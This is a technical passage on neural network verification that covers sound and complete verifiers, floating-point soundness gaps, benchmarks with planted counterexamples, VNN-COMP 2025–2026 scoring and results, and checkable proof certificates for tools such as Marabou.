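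Bound propagation by itself is sound but incomplete, because it may return "unknown". Branch-and-bound can make it complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is a linear function on that part of the input set. If the query's conditions are also linear, standard methods can decide that case exactly. The number of sign combinations is finite, so the search must end.

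The search may take a long time, though. A network with 300 ReLU units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds usually rule out nearly all of them, but the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex showed that the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The developers of the verifier PyRAT therefore call it complete for ReLU networks "given enough time" in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

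Users rarely have unlimited time. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 2,994 queries, or 5%, ran out of time. For one network, 14% did. These networks had been trained to make robustness proofs possible, so ordinary networks may well be harder to verify.

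### Simpler programs with harder specifications

In some ways a network is much easier to analyse than a C or Java program. Its whole computation consists of a few kinds of operation, with no pointers, reflection or `eval`, so a verifier doesn't have to leave out language features as soundy analysers do.

But the network repeats these operations many times, and each layer can loosen the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided networks between two GPUs and, to reduce communication, used plain intervals for some of the inner layers. This barely changed the final bounds for a two-layer network, but it moved them by more than 700 for a six-layer network with 256 units per layer. Bounds that loose are still sound, but they are unlikely to prove anything useful.

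Networks also lack an obvious specification. Astrée only has to look for runtime errors, but an image classifier can have none and still mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. People use networks for this task largely because nobody can write a formula that defines which images show a stop sign.

Local robustness avoids this problem by taking the right answer from a labelled example and requiring the network to give the same answer for every nearby input. The proof does not cover images further away, including other photographs of the same sign. If the label is wrong, the verifier may prove that the network gives the wrong answer for every nearby input.

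Queries about language require sentences to be turned into numbers first. The safeNLP queries in the 2026 competition concern small networks that check, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and converted each one into a list of 30 numbers. The query covers the smallest box that contains all these lists, and the network must classify every point in the box the same way. Some rewordings may fall outside the box, where a proof doesn't apply. A counterexample may also be a point that corresponds to no sentence, so although tools found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 queries, this doesn't show that the network would misclassify a real sentence in each case.

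ACAS Xu has clearer specifications because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Other queries in the competition are also based on engineering limits, such as how much power can flow through an electricity line. Verification is most informative for networks like these, whose intended behaviour people can state without pointing to examples.

### What exactly is the question?

Most verifiers in the competition read queries in a common language, VNN-LIB. The networks come in separate files in the ONNX format. This lets people verify the same file they later run, but the meaning of a query is incomplete without that file.

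*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists three gaps in the first version of the language. It had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. Users could not specify whether the numbers in a query were real numbers or the limited-precision numbers that computers use. It also had no formal semantics defining what a query meant, so nobody could formally prove that a verifier answered its queries correctly.

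Queries did not specify number types, which left a serious ambiguity. The arguments above for bounds, lines and splits all assume exact real arithmetic, but a network normally runs in floating point, which rounds its results. One tool could therefore check a query under real arithmetic and another could check it under floating point, and both could be correct even if their results differed.

In version 2.0, the query about the first example looks like this (leaving out the line with the version number):

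```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

The last line is the opposite of what we want to prove, because a VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. Its formal meaning is:

there is an input X for which every assertion is true.

If a verifier shows that this is false, y is always less than 1.5.

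A user who writes `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. If the user writes `float32`, the query is about 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, and a proof about real numbers doesn't answer it. Roy and colleagues chose to support verifiers that reason only about real numbers because many existing tools work this way, and they hope this will give those tools a path towards handling floating point soundly.

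The new version also supports queries about several networks, or several copies of one. Suppose a network predicts how long an aircraft part will last, and we want to prove that more wear never increases the prediction. This means comparing the network's outputs for two inputs. Under version 1.0, people had to merge two copies of the network into one file, so they verified a different file from the one they used. Version 2.0 lets them declare two networks and state that they are equal.

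ONNX still has no formal semantics. A working group has been developing one for part of the format since 2024 but has announced no release date. Roy and colleagues therefore list the definitions that a semantics for VNN-LIB needs from the file format, such as the set of values each number type stands for and the function each network computes. They call this list a "network theory". Once someone supplies these definitions for a version of ONNX, the meaning of every query follows. The researchers checked the consistency of their own definitions in the proof assistant Agda, but a full account of what a floating-point query means still requires a formal semantics for ONNX.

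Matthew Daggitt, one of the language's designers, announced the new standard on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025. All the main benchmarks in the 2026 competition included queries in version 2.0, and tools used the older version when they encountered a construct they didn't recognise.

### How large a network can be verified?

Ladner and colleagues give results for networks of very different sizes. These are some of α,β-CROWN's, using a single GPU with 24 GB of memory:

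| Networks | Parameters in each | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
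| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every query about VGG-16 and only 62% of those about the transformers. Some of the VGG-16 queries allow just one pixel to change, and the time limit for VGG-16 averaged 20 minutes per query, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The set of transformer queries also excludes those that a simple method could prove.

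Verifying transformers, the design behind large language models, takes more complicated approximations than the two lines for ReLU, because transformers multiply varying quantities together and use smooth functions. The competition's designers made its transformers easier to verify by limiting them to two or three layers and replacing one standard operation. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, but the designers had excluded nearly all queries with counterexamples and warn that this set may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

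Large language models are far bigger than any of these networks. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, and a verifier also has to store its bounds and lines.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work across two GPUs to reduce memory use. One method halved peak memory but gave looser bounds for deeper networks. Another kept the bounds identical and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with wide layers. They also computed bounds for a network with over a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer and they built it to measure memory use. During branch-and-bound, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory, and neither method divides them between the GPUs.

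*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a complete but old and small language model. The goal was to check whether the model's predicted next token (a word or part of a word) would stay the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. The method estimates how much the output could change and multiplies part of this estimate by a safety factor. Random sampling and deliberate attacks exposed some wrong verdicts with a factor of 1.5, but none in 150 trials on GPT-2 with a factor of 2. A factor chosen this way could still be too small for an untested input, so the method is not sound.

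## Are today's neural network verifiers sound?

A verifier can approve a property that fails for the deployed network. Sometimes this happens because the proof assumes exact real arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its results. In other cases the verifier's code has a bug. The two problems need different remedies, since a verifier with no bugs could still assume the wrong arithmetic. Researchers have found both problems in leading tools, although the best tools now give very few answers that anyone can show to be wrong.

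### The order of addition

A 64-bit floating-point number ("double precision") has 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but only the even ones from there to 2⁵⁴. So 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. Under the usual rule for ties, it rounds to the one whose 53rd significant digit is 0, which is 2⁵³.

This means that the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 depends on where we start:

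```
(2^53 + 1) + 1   gives   2^53
(1 + 1) + 2^53   gives   2^53 + 2
```

The computer rounds twice in the upper line, losing 1 each time, but it never has to round in the lower line, so that result is exact.

Suppose a verifier computes interval bounds for 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 by adding the ones first, getting [2, 2] and then [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2]. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as Astrée does, changes nothing here because both sums are exact. The bounds are correct for real arithmetic, but a computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones in double precision returns 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. The verifier would therefore prove that the sum is greater than 2⁵³, even though the computer's result violates that property.

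If the verifier also started with the large number, rounding outwards would give [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and then [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4], which contains the computer's result. So outward rounding works if the verifier adds in the same order as the computer. Astrée can rely on this because the C language fixes the order of floating-point additions. A network file in the ONNX format specifies a matrix multiplication but leaves the order of additions to the software and hardware. A GPU may split a long sum among many parallel threads, and the order may change from one run to the next. A verifier can't try every order, because there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers.

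### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the network computed in exact real arithmetic. It is practically sound if its proofs hold for the network as it runs on its actual hardware and software, including the effects of rounding.

To state this precisely, suppose the property is that the output f(x) is never negative. Let E be the environment in which the network runs, including its number format, hardware and order of operations, and let r(x, E) be the set of outputs that the network might return there for input x. A theoretically sound verifier approves the property only if

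for every x in X, f(x) ≥ 0.

A practically sound one approves it only if

for every x in X that the computer can represent, and every z in r(x, E), z ≥ 0.

Neither condition implies the other. Rounding can push a slightly positive output below zero. It can also turn a slightly negative output into 0, and the only counterexample to the theoretical property may be a number that the computer can't represent.

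Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not make it practically sound, because it would still analyse the theoretical network rather than the one the computer runs. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic and related, more precise methods, which theoretically sound verifiers rely on, are not practically sound in general. Their argument uses only sums of constants, like the one above, and it applies to networks because every layer computes sums. Interval bounds contain the computer's result if the verifier knows which order of addition gives the smallest or largest value, but finding that order can take far more computation.

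They knew of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary, although some developers claim theirs are. They also showed that people can build networks to exploit this gap, and every verifier they tested failed on such networks. This is mainly a danger for someone verifying a network from a stranger.

PyRAT's developers do claim floating-point soundness, but only on ordinary processors (CPUs). They make this claim in their description for the 2026 competition, quoted by Ladner and colleagues, yet they entered the tool on a machine with a GPU. They don't say in the description whether the claim covers a network that adds its numbers in a different order.

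Researchers first demonstrated such numerical failures in 2021. Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. Zombori and colleagues instead exploited rounding inside the verifier. Some complete verifiers describe a counterexample as a set of equations and inequalities, then use a general-purpose solver to look for a solution. If the solver finds none, the verifier reports a proof. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* had warned in 2019 that a floating-point solver may wrongly report that a solvable system has no solution. A verifier that relies on such a solver can be wrong even about the theoretical network. According to Szász and colleagues, sound verifiers based on bound propagation don't have this weakness.

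One way around the problem is to change the network's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. A verifier can bound their rounding error, which makes practically sound verification possible.

### Does rounding matter if nobody exploits it?

The example with 2⁵³ is extreme, because networks rarely add such large numbers to such small ones. A standard estimate from numerical analysis shows what to expect. If a computer adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

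(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers and 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit ones. For 2⁵³, 1 and 1, this gives 2, which is exactly the error that occurred. Now suppose a unit in a network adds 1,000 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic and their absolute values total 100. The limit is then about 0.006, and the real error is usually much smaller because many of the individual errors cancel.

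An error of this size doesn't matter if the property holds by a wide margin. For example, the small network in the previous section never returns more than 1, and the property allows anything below 1.5. But in a deep network, later layers can magnify an early error.

A verifier's result may not show how wide the margin is. Branch-and-bound stops working on a case as soon as the bound passes the required value, so the tool may have proved only that the output stays barely above zero, even if the true margin is large. Users can require a larger margin, for example that the correct class win by 0.01 instead of by any amount. This would protect them against small rounding errors, but proving that the margin is large enough would require a limit on the error in their own environment.

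Some evidence suggests that rounding affects ordinary networks too. Szász and colleagues cite one study in which the choice of platform significantly changed networks' outputs, and another in which reordering the additions produced misclassified inputs. At the 2025 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers had not noticed this in earlier years.

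Rounding probably changes answers less often than these cases suggest. A tool searching for a counterexample can stop at the first input that violates the property, however narrowly, and rounding can undo a narrow violation. When users trained the network themselves and the property holds by some margin, an ordinary bug in the verifier seems a greater risk than rounding.

### Hiding known counterexamples

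Ordinary bugs are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to many difficult queries. If a verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof looks correct. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query about a set of small vision transformers, and no competitor had found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

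Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, recount this episode and describe a way to catch such errors. They trained networks to contain counterexamples chosen in advance, so they knew that the property was false and that any verifier that reported the property as proved was wrong.

The counterexamples had to be hard to find. Most verifiers first run a quick search that follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, and they start the slower proof only if this search fails. An easily found counterexample would therefore never test the part of the verifier that constructs proofs.

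For each network, Zhou and colleagues generated 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of these, they picked a point near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it, aiming for the wrong class to score only 0.01 higher than the labeled class. At the same time, they trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. These goals conflict, and fixing one weakness often brought back an earlier one. They therefore trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds instead of just the latest. The other ten inputs had no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

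They then attacked each network much harder, with up to 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample that these attacks exposed. Of 260, 206 survived, spread over 25 of the 26 networks. These are the results for four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per query:

| Verifier | Hidden counterexamples | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on ReLU signs and similar cases | 206 | 10 |
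| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input set | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on ReLU signs and similar cases | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input set | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

(The last two didn't support the vision transformers, which contained 20 of the counterexamples.)

All the wrong proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were about networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window over its input and averages the values inside. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which calculated them as if the window always moved by its own width. In a simplified example, a window two values wide moves three places at a time over five values, a to e. The network averages a with b, and d with e. The library would have computed bounds for the averages of a with b, and c with d. If e can be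 as large as 10 and the other values lie between 0 and 1, the second average can reach 5.5, but the library's upper bound would be 1.

Like the analyser that skipped pointer writes, the library accepted something it didn't handle correctly and gave no warning. Comparing tools can also miss such a bug, since α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have made the same mistakes. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

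Marabou's wrong proofs involved the vision transformers and a network that used tanh, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it interacted with the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

A clean result on these tests is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because a tool that answers "unknown" makes no mistakes and the networks were difficult to verify. PyRAT proved only 25% of the properties that had no planted counterexample on one group of simple convolutional networks, and 12.5% on another. Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept the networks small so that more tools could reach an answer, which means the tests could miss bugs that appear only in large networks.

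Developers can also test for bad bounds without a counterexample. The verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside it stay within the computed bounds, much as the Frama-C team checked its analyser against real executions. In the pooling example, a single run with d = 1 and e = 10 would produce 5.5 where the bound is 1, which would expose the bug even if the property being verified were true.

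### Shrinking a failing case

After a test shows that a verifier is wrong, finding the bug may be difficult if the network has thousands of units. Elsaleh and Katz built a tool for this, described in *DelBugV* (2023). It starts from a query on which one verifier reports a proof and another reports a counterexample. If running the network on the counterexample confirms that it violates the property, the verifier that reported the proof is faulty. Otherwise, the verifier that reported the counterexample is faulty.

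The tool then applies delta debugging, an established technique for simplifying a failing test. It makes the network smaller, runs the query again, and keeps the smaller network if the faulty verifier still gives a wrong answer. The right answer may change as the network shrinks, so the tool uses the other verifier as the reference at each stage. The developers end up with a much smaller network that still triggers the bug.

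This makes known failures easier to repair but doesn't discover new ones. It also needs a second verifier that gets the query right, and there may not be one if the verifiers share the library that contains the bug.

### How VNN-COMP scores answers

A verifier in VNN-COMP earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for an incorrect one. It gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. If a tool's answers are right with probability p, answering pays on average when

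10p − 150(1 − p) > 0,

so p must be above 150/160, or 93.75%. This is close to SV-COMP's threshold of about 94%.

The calculation assumes that the judges recognise every wrong answer. For most queries they don't know the truth in advance, so they accept a proof unless some tool supplies a valid counterexample. Let q be the probability that somebody exposes a wrong proof. The average score for claiming a proof is then

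10 − 160q(1 − p).

If every wrong proof is exposed (q = 1), the threshold for p is again 93.75%. If only half are exposed, claiming a proof raises the expected score once p is above 87.5%. The expected penalty for guessing is therefore smallest on difficult queries, where counterexamples are hard to find.

### Why the 2025 error counts changed

The counterexamples that depended on the machine forced the 2025 organisers to decide what counts as a violation. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when the organisers ran it on their own machine. The other also accepted inputs that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. These are the numbers of answers judged incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample in the main track:

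| Verifier | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tools gave the same answers in both cases, but the tolerance allowed more counterexamples to count against other tools' proofs. NeuralSAT's accepted proofs, for example, fell by 12, from 1,382 to 1,370, and its incorrect answers rose by 12. For each of the other four tools, the rise in incorrect answers also equaled the drop in accepted proofs. No tool's number of accepted counterexamples changed.

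Some of the proofs counted as additional errors may be correct. The previous section described a network whose output t never exceeds 0.5. Suppose a verifier correctly proves that t is always less than 0.5000005. A real counterexample would need t to be at least 0.5000005, but with the tolerance, 0.4999995 is enough. Any input that gives t = 0.5 is then accepted as a counterexample to the correct proof. Without a tolerance, a wrong proof can go uncounted if rounding on the organisers' machine hides a real violation. The true number of wrong proofs could therefore be higher or lower than either count.

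SobolBox's numbers are large because it reports that a property holds whenever its search finds no violation. It samples many inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs, which under-approximates the network's behaviour. The tool's developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

The choice made little difference to the ranking. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that it only swapped fifth and sixth place.

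### The 2026 rules

For the July 2026 competition, the organisers kept the scoring but changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software, on a CPU, and compare the output with the property:

| Result of the check | Points for the tool | Counts against other tools' proofs? |
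|---|---|---|
| The output violates the property | 10 | Yes |
| The output misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | No |
| Anything else | −150 | No |

Tools therefore no longer lose points for a near miss. But one tool can now earn 10 points for proving a property while another earns 10 for a counterexample to it, even though they can't both be right about the same mathematical function.

The rules also combine the two kinds of soundness. Most verifiers prove properties of the theoretical network, but the organisers test counterexamples on a network that rounds. A verifier whose proof is correct in real arithmetic could still lose 150 points if rounding in ONNX Runtime produces a violation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details and describe the rule as a compromise. Using the same specified software for every check makes the judgement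 repeatable, but the result may not hold for a user who runs the network elsewhere.

### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 queries:

| Rank | Verifier | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Incorrect or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
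| 5 | NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The last column doesn't separate wrong proofs from invalid counterexamples, which matters most for Agate. Its developer says a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples the tool wrote out. On the safeNLP queries about classifying sentences, Agate lost points on 661 answers, and other tools found valid counterexamples to 662 of these queries. Most of Agate's verdicts there were therefore probably right, even though its counterexamples were invalid.

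On the same queries, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones. Its success rate of 91.8% was below the threshold of 93.75%, so the penalty brought its total to −3,270 points. nnenum gave 841 correct answers and 54 incorrect ones, a success rate of 94.0%, and finished with 310 points out of a possible 10,800. The organisers treat a negative total for a set of queries as zero, so NeuralSAT would have ranked no higher if it had skipped these queries.

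Two of the competition's query sets test for soundness. One consists of 100 networks that encode logical formulas, half of which have a solution, so its designer knew every answer in advance. SuperSimple lost points on 14 of these queries, and CORA lost points on one. The other set applies the SoundnessBench idea to two larger networks. In 2025, every query in it had a counterexample and the published description said so, so a developer could avoid mistakes by never claiming a proof. The 2026 version also included properties that tools could prove. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect answers out of 35. The α,β-CROWN team, which had proposed the set, had one out of 60, its only incorrect answer in the main track.

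For most other queries, the judges have no independent way to recognise a wrong proof. SobolBox only samples inputs, yet it earned credit for nine proofs on 21 queries about image generators, where no other tool earned credit for more than eight. NNV and n2v also include a statistical method that gives probabilistic guarantees, and the competition has no separate category for these. ACT's 200 vision-transformer proofs deserve extra caution, because Marabou's wrong proofs in 2023 were about the same kind of network and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

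Stanley Bak, one of the competition's organisers, and Doug Wehbe created Vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It gave 3,108 accepted answers and none that the judges found incorrect. If one in a thousand of its answers had been detectably wrong, and the errors were independent, its chance of a clean record would have been only about 4%. But many of the queries are public ones from earlier competitions, so developers can fix their tools' errors on them beforehand. A wrong proof would also go undetected if no competitor found a counterexample.

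## Can a neural network verifier be proved correct or made to show its proof?

If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it. A verdict that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way, so VNN-COMP's judges accept it unless a competitor refutes it.

Two remedies carry over from compilers. The verifier can supply a certificate with each verdict, or its developers can prove the tool itself correct.

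Some true properties probably have no certificate that is both short and quick to check. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so if every true property had such a certificate, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect. The practical question is how large certificates get on the queries people actually ask.

### Farkas vectors

A version of Marabou has produced certificates since 2022. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains that each certificate is a tree of case splits with a Farkas vector at every leaf.

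A Farkas vector is a list of multipliers that combines linear constraints into an obvious contradiction. Suppose x must be at least 2 and at most 1. We can write this as

x − 2 ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0.

If we multiply each inequality by 1 and add them, x cancels and we get −1 ≥ 0. This is false, so no x meets both constraints, and (1, 1) is a Farkas vector. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, even if finding them takes a long computation.

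Marabou gives every variable a lower bound l and an upper bound u, and writes all other linear constraints as equations with 0 on the right. The Farkas vector has one multiplier for each equation, and together they produce a single equation

c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0.

The checker computes the largest possible value of the left side, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient. If this maximum is below 0, the equation can't hold. The small example becomes x − y = 0, with x at most 1 and y at least 2, so the left side is at most 1 − 2 = −1.

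### A certificate for a small network

ReLU isn't linear, so a certificate for a network also needs case splits. Take the earlier network with h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and y = h1 + h2, where x lies between −1 and 1. To prove that y is always less than 1.5, the verifier must show that no input gives y ≥ 1.5. Marabou adds a variable for the gap between each ReLU's output and its input. In slightly simplified form, the equations are:

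```
(1)  h1 + h2 - y  = 0
(2)  h1 - x  - a1 = 0
(3)  h2 + x  - a2 = 0
```

Both h1 and h2 lie in [0, 1]. If a ReLU is on, its output equals its input, so its gap is 0. If it is off, its output is 0. This gives a certificate with three leaves:

```
first unit off (h1 = 0)
    multipliers (1, 0, 0)
    h1 + h2 - y  is at most  0 + 1 - 1.5 = -0.5
first unit on (a1 = 0)
    second unit off (h2 = 0)
        multipliers (1, 0, 0)
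        h1 + h2 - y  is at most  1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5
    second unit on (a2 = 0)
        multipliers (1, -1, -1)
        a1 + a2 - y  is at most  0 + 0 - 1.5 = -1.5
```

A checker confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU in the query, then recomputes the three maximums. It doesn't need Marabou's code for choosing splits or solving linear systems.

Marabou can also avoid the second split. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, so the second unit's input, −x, is at most 0 and h2 must be 0. Isac and colleagues call this kind of deduction a bound-tightening lemma. It depends on how ReLU behaves as well as on the linear equations, so the certificate has to record it separately and the checker needs an extra rule for it.

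### A checker with a soundness proof

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that calculates in floating point, and nobody has proved it correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), built a second checker and proved it correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so they can run the code they proved directly, without an unproved extractor like CompCert's. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers, which removes rounding errors from the check.

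Their theorem is that, for any query Q and certificate tree T,

check(Q, T) = true ⇒ Q has no solution.

The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, a solution would make the left side of the combined equation equal 0, but the checker has shown that the left side is always negative. At a split, any solution of the query must satisfy the bounds in one of the two branches, because every ReLU is either on or off. So if neither branch has a solution, the query has none.

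The theorem holds even if Marabou supplies bad multipliers. The checker then rejects the certificate and can identify the part of the tree that failed.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a network with 137 ReLU units that predicts vehicle collisions and on robot controllers with 32. Marabou produced 506 certificates. They ran the checker on the 456 smaller than 5 megabytes, and it accepted all of them.

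| Average time per query | Marabou's verification | Marabou's own checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The proved checker takes four to five times as long as Marabou took to solve the problem, which is disappointing because checking should be much easier than searching. It is also hundreds or thousands of times slower than the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness to exact arithmetic and to storing the data in simple lists, and they expect better data structures to help considerably. They also had to switch off Marabou's bound-tightening lemmas because the proved checker didn't support them.

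### The size of certificates

With the lemmas switched on, certificates become very large. Isac and colleagues measured an average of about 302,000 Farkas vectors per certificate for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU units each. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries with a limit of 16 gigabytes.

Many of these vectors are unnecessary, because Marabou records each lemma when it finds it, whether or not the final proof will use it. To remove the surplus, Isac and colleagues start at each leaf and trace which bounds its Farkas vector uses, which lemmas supplied those bounds, and which earlier lemmas those lemmas depend on. They then delete everything the trace doesn't reach.

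Their second step uses the distance between a leaf's maximum and 0. In the small network, the lemma h2 ≤ 0 lowers the maximum of h1 + h2 − y from 0.5 to −0.5, so the proof needs it. If the query were whether y could reach 2.5, the maximum would be −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it. Both are negative, so the proof could omit the lemma.

These are the average results on four of the six sets of queries, using Marabou's own checker:

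| Queries | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s | +11% |
| CORA image classifier | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +24% |
| SafeNLP sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +2% |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −2% |

The first step accounted for most of the improvement. By itself, it also stopped Marabou from running out of memory on ACAS Xu and raised the number of properties proved there from 82 to 107, although 29 queries now timed out. One ACAS Xu query had either failed its certificate check or run out of memory. Isac and colleagues suspect that rounding made Marabou unstable on this query, and a user would have had no warning of that without a certificate.

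Even with smaller certificates, this version of Marabou is much slower than the fastest verifiers. It settled at most 151 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries with a five-hour limit for each, whereas α,β-CROWN settled all 186 in the 2026 competition. This version of Marabou ran reasonably well on only four VNN-COMP benchmark sets, and Isac and colleagues tested it on all four.

### Certificates for simplified networks

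Some verifiers save time by analysing a smaller network that over-approximates the original. A certificate for the smaller network isn't enough, because the simplification might be wrong. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a certificate with two parts:

- a proof that the simplified network has no counterexample;
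- a proof that if the simplified network has none, neither does the original.

Marabou can supply the first part. The second part uses proof rules worked out for the method in the verifier CORA, which merges units whose outputs barely change. In the paper's example, two units always output 0 and a third outputs something between 0.09 and 0.11. The next layer multiplies these outputs by 1, 1 and −5, so their total contribution lies between −0.55 and −0.45. CORA removes all three units and adds an unknown constant from that interval. The simplified network can still produce every output that the original can, and perhaps some others.

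A checker only has to recompute the intervals, which it can do in exact arithmetic, and confirm that the weights of the remaining units haven't changed. It doesn't have to decide which units to merge.

To save work, any fast verifier could first test the simplified network, and Marabou would build a certificate only if that test succeeded. If the test finds a counterexample that is not a counterexample for the original network, the verifier makes the simplification more precise and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give smaller certificates, but in 2025 they had not yet implemented or measured the method.

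### Checking bounds in Lean

The fastest verifiers rely on bound propagation, and Isac and colleagues leave certificates for it to future work. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap in the proof assistant Lean. Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang, who co-wrote it, also lead the α,β-CROWN team.

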